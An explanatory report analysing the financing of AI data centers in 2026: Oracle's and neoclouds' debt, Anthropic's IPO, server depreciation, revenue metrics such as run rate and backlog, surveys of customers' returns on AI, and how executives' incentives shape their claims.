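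A take-or-pay contract prevents such a drop as long as the customer can pay and the contract lasts as long as the loan. If the customer defaults, the lenders can seize the chips, and then the resale price matters. The table follows the same loan and compares it with two possible paths for the value of the equipment, in millions of dollars:

| End of year | Loan still owed | Equipment loses 25% a year | Equipment loses 40% a year |
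|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 750 | 600 |
| 2 | 521 | 563 | 360 |
| 3 | 362 | 422 | 216 |
| 4 | 189 | 316 | 130 |

Selling the equipment always repays the loan if chips lose value on the slower path, but never if they follow the faster one. On that faster path, a default at the end of the second year costs the lenders $161 million, nearly a third of what they are owed. People disagree about how fast chips lose value, and the answer could change when rents fall, so a neocloud's lenders are relying mostly on its customers' credit. CoreWeave relied on few customers when it went public in 2025, and Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue the year before.

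### Oracle's smaller cushion

Oracle is much larger and more established than CoreWeave, but it also depends on borrowed money and one big customer. On July 9, 2026, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above "junk", or debt below investment grade. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA. S&P expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more than its operations would bring in in fiscal 2027, nearly double the earlier forecast.

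S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. OpenAI also made up about 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog in January, but Microsoft could lose that business and still pay for its data centers out of its other profits. Oracle would have much less profit from other business to pay for its own.

Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, puts Oracle's more recent obligations at $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts. OpenAI now accounts for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog, which is also roughly $300 billion. Oracle has therefore promised its landlords and suppliers about as much as OpenAI has promised Oracle. If OpenAI paid late or negotiated a discount, Oracle would still owe its own bills in full.

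Investors have become much more worried about Oracle. On November 12, insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $300,000 a year. Dubitsky puts the price a year earlier at less than $60,000. An $18 billion loan for a New Mexico data center linked to Oracle was trading at 90 cents on the dollar, so its holders had lost about $1.8 billion on paper.

The price of default insurance gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a seller charging $300,000 a year breaks even when the chance of default is about 5% a year, or 23% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because the price covers a payment for taking the risk as well as the average loss. Still, the figure is high for a company with an investment-grade rating.

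Dubitsky thinks S&P's rating of Oracle should be six notches lower. Koharki (2026) also disputes the rating in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, but accepts that rating agencies may give companies time to prove a new business. The case for waiting is that Oracle spends first and receives most of OpenAI's payments later, so its finances should improve without any change in its plans if OpenAI pays on schedule. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk in July.

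Another downgrade could make the problem worse. If it lowered Oracle's bonds to junk, some insurers and bond funds would have to sell them because they are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, and new lenders would demand more interest. On $42 billion of new borrowing, each extra percentage point would cost Oracle $420 million a year.

### Who holds the debt

Highly rated hyperscaler bonds are spread among the mutual funds, pension funds and insurers that buy most corporate debt. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier debt that finances data-center projects. Business development companies are funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses, and many sell their shares to individuals.

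Some of these private funds are already short of investors. Withdrawals from business development companies exceeded new money, and funds were still limiting them, according to an account of the Fed's report in 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but also leave it with less money for the next data center.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-center developers, private lenders, utilities and related businesses. That total counts a safe loan to Microsoft the same way as a risky one to a neocloud, so it isn't an estimate of what the banks could lose. Banks often lend to private credit funds instead of directly to the builder, so the fund's investors take the first losses and the bank loses money only if those losses are large.

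Nobody can add up these layers with much confidence, because one data center can appear as a hyperscaler's lease, a developer's loan and a bank's credit line to the fund that made the loan. The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total possible exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That total includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors may sell more widely in a panic because they can't tell who holds the risk. The Bank of England is studying how private markets would cope with a shock and plans to publish a full report in the second quarter of 2027.

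### Selling shares to the public

A company that sells shares never has to repay the buyers, so shares suit an AI developer with large bills and uncertain revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. That broke the record for the largest initial public offering, which SpaceX had set in June (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares, worth up to about $16 billion, for individual investors.

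Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while worries about AI pushed major US stock indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently wanted this company's shares even as they became more cautious about the industry. Their money would cover Anthropic's $70.7 billion of commitments for the first year, but only 9% of the $900.9 billion total.

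SpaceX's shareholders also have a stake in Anthropic's success, because Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. The two share sales brought in different investors, but both groups would suffer if Anthropic's customers bought less.

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares was far greater than the supply. OpenAI will need that to remain true, because in July it expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in by 2030. Raising that much from share sales alone would take more than three offerings the size of Anthropic's.

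Buyers of these shares are also betting that someone will build more data centers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, which would reach $344 billion after four years of 50% annual growth. If Anthropic still earned $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would then need about $200 billion of compute a year, five times what it was using. If limited capacity held growth to 20% a year, revenue would reach $141 billion. An investor who valued the company at a fixed multiple of revenue in four years would then pay 59% less than if it grew by 50% a year.

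Better software or cheaper chips could let Anthropic earn more from each dollar of compute, so growth and spending don't have to rise at the same rate. But a share price based on 50% annual growth would be hard to justify if construction paused for long. The share price also depends on the bond market, because many of the landlords who would build the extra capacity have to borrow.

### What lenders and shareholders want

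At best, a lender gets its money back with interest. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, but their potential gains have no limit. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why this can lead shareholders to favor risks that lenders would reject.

Suppose a company owes 100 and has two plans. The cautious plan will leave it with assets worth 120. The expansion will leave it with either 200 or 60, with equal probability.

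| Plan | Average value of assets | Lenders receive on average | Shareholders receive on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Expansion | 130 | 80 | 50 |

On average, the expansion is worth 10 more, but shareholders gain 30 while lenders lose 20. If it fails, lenders get only 60 of the 100 they are owed, and shareholders get nothing. This conflict between shareholders and lenders is much weaker at a company like Microsoft, whose assets would still cover its debts after a failed expansion, and strongest at heavily indebted companies such as neoclouds.

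Lenders who foresee this ask for protection in advance, such as collateral, higher interest, a first claim on customers' payments or limits on further borrowing. They can also refuse to lend. Matt Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of AI development. Investors showed some signs of resistance in August, when they withdrew an unusually large share of their early orders for new US bonds, according to 金融界. Companies still sold a record amount of investment-grade debt that month.

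Alphabet's share sales also set the interests of bondholders against those of shareholders. Raising $84.8 billion from new shareholders gives bondholders a larger cushion, because the company can build without adding to its debts. But existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company, and some were unhappy enough to sell in October. Shareholders want more spending only when the growth it brings is worth more than the money or ownership they give up for it.

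Lenders sometimes want spending to continue. A half-finished data center earns no rent and is hard to sell, so its lenders may lend more to finish it even after they have lost confidence in the borrower. They also want the tenant to keep growing, because growth makes the rent safer. But they have good reason to hope nobody builds a cheaper data center nearby before their loan is repaid.

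## How returns on AI spending are measured

A lender or shareholder can reach different conclusions from the same accounts about whether a data center is worth its cost, depending on the measure used. A data center that is profitable by one measure may still earn less than its investors could have made elsewhere.

### The payback condition

Wang and Chen propose a simple test for cloud companies. AI spending pays for itself in a given year if:

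AI revenue ≥ capex / L + operating costs + r × K

AI revenue and operating costs are totals for the year. Operating costs include electricity, cooling, networking, staff and maintenance. L is the useful life of the equipment in years, so capex / L is one year's depreciation. K is the capital invested in the equipment. The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders could expect from another investment of similar risk.

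Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers, spends $15 billion a year running them and has a cost of capital of 10%. The revenue it needs in the first year depends heavily on L (amounts in billions of dollars):

| Useful life | Depreciation | Operating costs | Cost of capital | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 16.7 | 15 | 10 | 41.7 |
| 4 years | 25.0 | 15 | 10 | 50.0 |
| 3 years | 33.3 | 15 | 10 | 58.3 |

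If the servers bring in $45 billion, the investment passes the test with a six-year life but not with a four-year one. Even with a six-year life, the result depends on the measure. The company reports an operating profit of $13.3 billion, which doesn't subtract a return for investors. Subtracting that cost of capital leaves $3.3 billion. Free cash flow in the first year is minus $70 billion because the company pays for the servers up front.

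The formula counts only the current year's capex, so a company that has been building for several years must add depreciation on its older equipment. One year's result can also be a poor guide to the return over the servers' life. Revenue of $38 billion a year for six years would repay the cost of the servers with a 10% return, even though it fails the test in the first year. Revenue that starts at $45 billion and falls by 20% a year passes at first, but the cash it brings in after running costs is worth only about $63 billion today.

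### How long companies expect servers to last

Companies estimate useful lives themselves, and their auditors check whether the estimates are reasonable. Most large companies lengthened their estimates between 2022 and 2025:

| Company | Useful life of servers in 2025 | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in mid-2022 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Up from 5 to 6 in 2024; back to 5 for some in 2025 |
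| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Up from 5 in fiscal 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Up from 5 in 2023 |

In the same month, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates its servers and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said AI technology was developing faster and expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating profit by about $700 million. Meta expected its change to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Nebius, a neocloud, used a period of only four years.

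*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) points out that changing the estimated life of an asset can distort profits even if the new estimate is right. Under US accounting rules, a company spreads the remaining book value over the remaining life and doesn't have to correct earlier years. Suppose a company expects $100 billion of servers to last four years and, after two years, extends that to six. It has $50 billion left to depreciate over four years, or $12.5 billion a year. If it had expected six years from the start, it would be charging $16.7 billion a year.

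The opposite mistake, overestimating how long servers will last, costs more in a single year. If a company plans for six years and learns after three that the servers will last only one more, it must charge the remaining $50 billion in that year, three times the previous year's depreciation.

US rules also let companies depreciate a complex asset as a whole, even if its parts wear out at different speeds. Cooper thinks the useful lives themselves seem reasonable and considers these rules a bigger problem.

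### Burry's criticism and Nvidia's reply

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the companies expect their AI chips to last much too long. He put the chips' useful life at two to three years because Nvidia releases better ones so quickly. On that basis, he estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

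That is about $59 billion a year, and the amount in dispute has grown with spending. If two-thirds of the four largest companies' 2026 capex goes to servers and similar equipment, they will spend roughly $490 billion on it. Annual depreciation on that equipment would be about $80 billion over six years or $160 billion over three. The difference of about $80 billion a year, from a single year's purchases, is already larger than Burry's yearly average.

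Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because they use them for that long. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Burry answered that a company may keep using a chip that earns very little.

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that its owner chose the right depreciation schedule or that the chip earned enough to justify its price. Rajgopal wants companies to publish enough about the age of their chips for investors to test each point separately.

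Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A year earlier, he had said that Microsoft spread out its purchases to avoid being stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. The two remarks are compatible, because a chip can remain useful and still be a worse purchase than one released a year later.

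### What old chips can still do

The physical evidence favors Nvidia. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, after nine years, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure.

Some critics cite a failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty processors or their memory. But Zeoli notes that a restart fixes most memory errors, so this does not mean that Meta replaced 220 chips. Operators of Delta, a US research cluster, replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 figure is rough, since it covers only 608 chips over 146 days.

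Rental prices are better evidence of what old chips are worth, and they have both fallen and risen. In June 2025, Amazon cut the price of renting some of its Nvidia machines by up to 45%. In January 2026, it raised the price of booking Nvidia machines for short periods by about 15%. That increase would have surprised an owner who expected rents to fall steadily, but it came during a shortage.

Long contracts cost less than half as much per year as contracts of a few months, which suggests that rents will fall. If a gigawatt rented for $40 billion in the first year and the price then fell by 38% a year, the rent would average about $19 billion a year over five years, near the top of the range for long contracts. But some of the discount probably has other causes. A builder may accept a lower rent because a long contract helps it borrow, and some customers signed before prices rose.

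Zeoli thinks companies are right to expect six years of use from a chip but shouldn't depreciate it evenly, because it earns most of its money early. Suppose $100 billion of servers bring in $60 billion in the first year, and revenue then falls by 20% a year while running costs stay at $15 billion. Over six years, the servers earn slightly more than a 10% return, so they were worth buying. But with even depreciation, the company reports an operating profit of $28 billion on them in the first year and a loss of $12 billion in the sixth.

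A company's total profit therefore depends on how fast it is growing. If it doubles its purchases of these servers every year, most of its equipment is new and its operating margin is about 37%. If it buys the same amount every year, the margin falls to about 14% once the equipment has aged, even though each server earns the same as before. If capex growth slows, returns could turn out to be lower than they looked, even without a drop in demand.

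### When AI gets cheaper

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of an AI model's ability, was falling about 13-fold a year. This could badly hurt someone who has just bought chips to last six years, because they can't reduce the price they have already paid. As St. Amant and colleagues argue, a provider's costs must fall at least as fast as its prices if it is to keep the same return on its investment, and hardware makes up a large part of those costs.

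But some of the savings come from better software and smaller models, which also let old chips do more. If software makes every chip 6.5 times as productive and new hardware doubles that, new chips produce 13 times as many answers as old chips did before. If the price per answer then falls to one-thirteenth, an old chip earns half as much as before, because it produces only 6.5 times as many answers. If the whole improvement came from software, the old chip would earn as much as before, provided customers wanted 13 times as many answers.

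In one such software improvement, St. Amant and colleagues at Microsoft grouped requests of similar length, instead of mixing long and short requests on the same machines, and needed only about half as many processors for one peak hour of real traffic. A cloud company could use the freed processors to serve waiting customers, but some processors would sit idle if it had too few customers.

Customers also don't keep buying models of the same ability. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 3% of what the third quarter's revenue would otherwise have been. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13% in a year, compared with the 92% implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic's customers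 seem to spend most of the savings on better models.

The 13-fold figure doesn't mean that a chip loses 92% of its earning power in a year. Customers will probably keep using old chips while computing power is scarce. The risk of old chips losing their earning power is greatest if new models need more memory than those chips have, or if so many new chips arrive that customers no longer need the old ones.

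### Run-rate revenue

AI developers grow so fast that last year's revenue is soon out of date, so they often quote run-rate revenue instead. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two (Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison 2026). For example, $4 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $1 billion of monthly subscription revenue would give a run rate of $64 billion.

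A run rate assumes that customers will buy as much in each of the next 12 months as they did in the last month, and it excludes costs. In July, Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $65 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Its second-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $46 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the July figure was a good forecast for that quarter. But if Anthropic counted sales the same way in both figures, growth must have slowed after July, because the two are so close.

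Growth forecasts widen the range much further. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and $193 billion if revenue grew at the slowest of eight rates from its past results. In both cases, they assume that revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. A buyer who paid $2 trillion for the whole company would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year in the first case, which is less than US government bonds pay, and 11.4% to 13.9% in the second.

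### Backlog

Backlog includes sales far into the future, but not the cost of delivering them. A cloud company with $100 billion of orders still has to pay for servers, and might spend $90 billion or $110 billion to earn that revenue. According to Rijo, Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion between the first two versions of its prospectus. An increase like that can add billions to a supplier's backlog before the supplier knows what the electricity or chips will cost.

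A supplier may have to leave much of a contract out of its backlog if the customer can cancel it cheaply, even if the announcement gave the full amount. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up $630 billion of Anthropic's contracts for computing services and equipment and finds that about 70% of that total is noncancelable.

When a company's customers pay by usage, backlog can greatly understate demand. Anthropic's backlog at the end of June was $10.8 billion, less than the $17 billion it took in over the next three months.

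### Adjusted operating margin

Operating margin is operating profit as a percentage of revenue. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted version, which excludes pay in the form of shares and non-cash charitable donations. The adjustment turned its third-quarter loss into a profit:

| Period in 2026 | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 8% | 19% |
| First half | −4% | 10% |
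| Third quarter | −3% | 15% |

The third-quarter difference is about $3.1 billion. The charge for Anthropic's donation-matching program accounts for about $2.0 billion of that, so the remaining $1.1 billion or so must be mostly share-based pay. Excluding the donation charge is fairly easy to defend if the aim is to judge whether the AI business earns money, but excluding share-based pay is harder to defend because Anthropic would probably have to pay its staff more cash without it.

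Anthropic includes the cost of computing power for research in its adjusted margin, which makes the measure stricter than one that counts only the cost of serving customers. Both versions of the margin fell in the third quarter.

### Paper gains and losses

Cloud companies can report large profits from AI developers before the developers have paid them anything. When a private company sells shares at a higher price, existing investors may have to raise the value of similar shares in their accounts. Amazon recorded about $50.5 billion of such increases on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly report cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

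The increase added to Amazon's profit before tax but brought in no cash. In the same quarter, Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months turned negative for the first time since 2023 (Chang, 2026, *AI's payback math*). The gain reflects something valuable, since investors had paid money for Anthropic's shares. But Amazon's shareholders can't use it to judge whether the company's data centers earn more than they cost, and Amazon would have to reverse some of it if Anthropic's share price fell far enough.

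Anthropic's accounts showed the opposite effect. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes that investors can exchange for shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Suppose a company borrows $1 billion with a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares are later worth $3 billion. The company records a $2 billion loss because the note is now worth more, even though the company will hand over shares instead of cash.

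Anthropic's net loss for those six months was one of the largest half-year losses any company has reported, but it made the business look far weaker than it was. The operating loss was only $693 million. The revaluation that enlarged the net loss reflected a real cost to earlier shareholders, who had promised new investors shares at what turned out to be a low price, but that cost was so large because Anthropic had become much more valuable. The same rise in value gave Amazon one of its largest gains.

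## What companies say about AI returns and how far their incentives explain it

Executives can choose which measures to emphasize. Amazon (2026) opened its third-quarter results with its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, and its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years. But *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that investors worried about the cash and about weak retail sales, and that the shares fell 7% in after-hours trading.

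Executives defend the spending by claiming that demand for computing power exceeds supply, that customers earn a return on AI, and that future AI will be capable enough to justify building now. Each claim needs its own evidence. Demand could exceed supply even if customers never earn a return, and customers could earn a good return on today's AI without that justifying the data centers planned for 2030.

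### Demand exceeds supply

On July 30, 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would not be able to meet all its demand in 2026, even after raising its spending plan to $220 billion, and that he expected the same in 2027. Shareholders who believe this are more likely to tolerate negative free cash flow, and customers who believe it have a reason to reserve capacity early. But the larger budget is poor evidence of unmet demand, because Amazon added the last $20 billion to cover higher prices for memory and other components, according to Millward (2026) in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

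Amazon's later results do support what Jassy said. Cloud revenue grew 39.3% in the third quarter, up from 37% in the second, and the backlog rose from $496 billion to $578 billion in three months, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that customers' forecasts implied its revenue would double next year, but that supply shortages would limit growth to about 70%. Martin (2026) estimates in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that this would leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Kress became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November. She then raised the growth forecast to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Talk of a shortage supports Nvidia's share price and encourages memory makers to build the factories Nvidia needs.

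Customers' forecasts are a weak basis for the $100 billion figure. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang explained in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) that buyers exaggerate their needs when they expect a supplier to ration its products. Suppose three customers each need 100 chips and expect to receive two-thirds of what they order. Each orders 150, so the supplier receives orders for 450 chips when they need only 300. Once the shortage ends, the customers cancel their orders for the extra 150 chips. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after its customers' orders collapsed.

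Nobody has shown that Nvidia's customers are exaggerating in this way. Martin quotes one reseller who says demand is "nonstop" even without financial help from suppliers, and another whose business customers may wait eight to 12 months. But the server maker Supermicro, which had built up stock, could ship some models in about two weeks, so the shortage isn't equally severe everywhere.

C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. On June 4 he told shareholders that demand exceeded what TSMC could produce, according to The News International's *AI demand is so high 'we can only produce so much'* (2026). Wei has an interest in high demand too, but he has a strong reason to check whether it is real, because TSMC would be left with idle factories if its customers were wrong. In January he told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether demand was real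 and had spoken directly to cloud companies before committing more than $50 billion to capital spending for the year.

The high price of short-term computing power also points to a real shortage in 2026. Jassy's remark that demand for 2028 is already "striking" is harder to assess, because much of the cloud companies' backlog comes from AI developers, some of which can pay only if they keep growing.

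### Customers earn a return

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told analysts in February 2026 that computing power now amounts to revenue for the companies that buy it. That is true of a cloud company that can rent out every server. But a law firm that uses AI running on those servers has to earn its return by doing better or cheaper legal work, which Nvidia knows little about.

Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said in October that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using the company's own chips. The savings are presumably relative to more expensive chips, so the figure doesn't show whether the customers' AI projects were worth their cost. Amazon would like customers to believe the projects were worthwhile, because those customers would then buy more.

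OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the same interest, so a concession from him is more informative. In June he called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far," according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The consulting firm Bain had just surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive." Bain sells advice on getting more value from AI, so it also gains if customers believe its finding.

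The best-known estimate of customers' returns is more than a year old. *The GenAI Divide*, published by a project at MIT in 2025, reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 managers at conferences and a review of about 300 public AI projects. The sample was small and wasn't chosen at random.

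The 95% figure refers to AI tools built for a particular task, and it counts organizations that never tried one as failures. About 60% of organizations had considered such a tool, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. So about one in four organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organizations putting them into use. The authors recommended technology for connecting AI agents as part of the solution, and they were developing such technology themselves.

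Later studies used larger samples, but their results still vary widely:

| Study | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton School, October 2025 | Survey of about 800 decision-makers at large US companies | About three-quarters reported a positive return |
| PwC, January 2026 | Survey of 4,454 chief executives | 56% saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI; 12% saw both |
| Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, February 2026 | Surveys of almost 6,000 executives in four countries | More than 80% saw no effect on productivity or employment over three years |
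| Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, February 2026 | Statistical comparison of more than 12,000 European firms | Adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4% |

The surveys disagree partly because they ask people at different levels of a company. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who cost $100,000 each. Two hundred of them use AI, which costs $2,000 a person and saves each of them 5% of their time. The manager who bought it counts $1 million of saved time against $400,000 of spending and reports a positive return. The chief executive reports no savings, because nobody left and payroll is the same as before. The saved time is valuable only if employees use it for something worthwhile.

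The European study is the best of the four for judging cause and effect. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is, so the study used the behavior of similar American firms to estimate how likely each European firm was to adopt it. It found that productivity rose mainly at medium-sized and large firms. The study doesn't show whether the gain exceeded everything firms spent on AI, and it mostly covers years before today's AI agents.

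Customers' spending is more recent evidence. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, which suggests that most of them thought they were getting some benefit. But a company may also buy AI because its competitors do, or because it expects to learn how to use it later. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, although most had seen no effect so far.

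### Future capabilities will justify the spending

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to imagine the AI industry not earning trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. On October 29, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon's cloud business would exceed $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. Investors who believe such forecasts will pay more for the companies' shares. Higher share prices let the companies raise money more cheaply and make the executives and employees who own shares wealthier.

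Jassy's window of five to ten years for reaching $1 trillion in annual cloud revenue allows for very different growth rates. Amazon's cloud revenue was running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter. If it grew by 40% a year for two years, as Jassy expects, it would reach about $360 billion in late 2028. It would then need to keep growing by about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion by 2031, but only by about 14% a year to reach it by 2036. An investor who overpaid because they expected the faster growth couldn't easily show that Jassy had been wrong.

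Outsiders can't test these forecasts against current results either. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier $965 billion valuation of Anthropic required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and a gross margin of 40–50%. PitchBook could compare that margin with its estimate for the second quarter, 44%, but no current filing can confirm revenue for 2030. It also calculated that Anthropic would be worth 70–81% less if its margin fell below 35%.

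Anthropic's plan depends on AI that helps build better AI. Mowshowitz notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. According to Rijo, Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic AI-driven progress. Anthropic lists this as a risk, partly because reaching that point would trigger extra safety rules, though an investor could take it as a reason to buy the shares. A company that only wanted to raise its share price would have less reason to mention the rules.

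### How incentives work without lies

Having a stake in a question can change what people honestly believe about it. In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, published in 1995, pairs of participants read the same documents from a real lawsuit. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each predicted how much the judge had awarded. A bonus for accuracy gave them a reason to predict honestly, yet those on the motorcyclist's side predicted about $14,500 more than those on the driver's side. The pairs also tried to negotiate a settlement, and 28% failed when participants learned their role before reading, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their role seems to have changed how they interpreted the documents.

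Eric Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism* (2004) explains how a company can also become too optimistic by choosing the most optimistic person from an unbiased group. Suppose ten managers estimate the return on a new data center that will really earn 8%. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The most optimistic of the ten will typically expect nearly 16%. If the company promotes that manager to present the project to investors, the presenter will sincerely expect about twice the true return.

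Enthusiastic executives may also spend more. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2005) classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options that most people would have cashed in. When their companies had plenty of cash, these executives increased investment more than others did.

An executive can support an honest belief with a favorable number, such as the run-rate revenue of a fast-growing company. Critics also choose numbers that support their view. In May, RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's run rate of $30 billion with the roughly $5 billion it had reportedly earned in total through 2025, which made the run rate look inflated. But Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to $46 billion a year, so $30 billion was too low as a forecast.

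A large announcement can also be accurate but misleading if it leaves out the conditions. About 70% of the money Google has promised or invested in Anthropic depends on performance targets, as does about 61% of Amazon's. Anthropic's first amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of its own commitments, but about $213.8 billion of that, almost a quarter, comes from contracts that a party can end or that take effect only if certain conditions are met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

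Investors have rewarded companies before just for claiming a link to a new technology. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business they did online.

In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (2024), Manish Jha and colleagues used ChatGPT to estimate companies' investment plans from transcripts of their earnings calls. Companies whose executives sounded keener to invest spent more over the next nine quarters, but their shares later performed worse than expected. The study covers all kinds of investment, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. It suggests that investors should take executives' spending plans seriously but be more careful about assuming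 that the spending will pay off.

### What companies announced and what they signed

If executives mainly announced large numbers to impress investors, we would expect many of the deals to shrink before anyone signed them. Several large AI deals give a mixed answer:

| Deal | Announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion (September 2025) | $30 billion (February 2026) |
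| OpenAI's use of Nvidia systems | At least 10 gigawatts (September 2025) | About 12 gigawatts, including planned purchases (August 2026) |
| OpenAI's total spending on compute | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (November 2025) | Target of about $600 billion by 2030 (February 2026), then $856 billion (July 2026) |
| Anthropic's first SpaceX contract | About $45 billion over three years (May 2026) | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice |

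Nvidia's investment in OpenAI best fits the suspicion that incentives shape what companies say about AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had called it the biggest AI infrastructure project in history, Quartz reports. Early in 2026, he told reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment," according to another Quartz article. The original announcement was accurate, because it said "up to" and described a letter of intent. But anyone who valued OpenAI or its suppliers as if the full sum were certain would have overestimated the investment by $70 billion.

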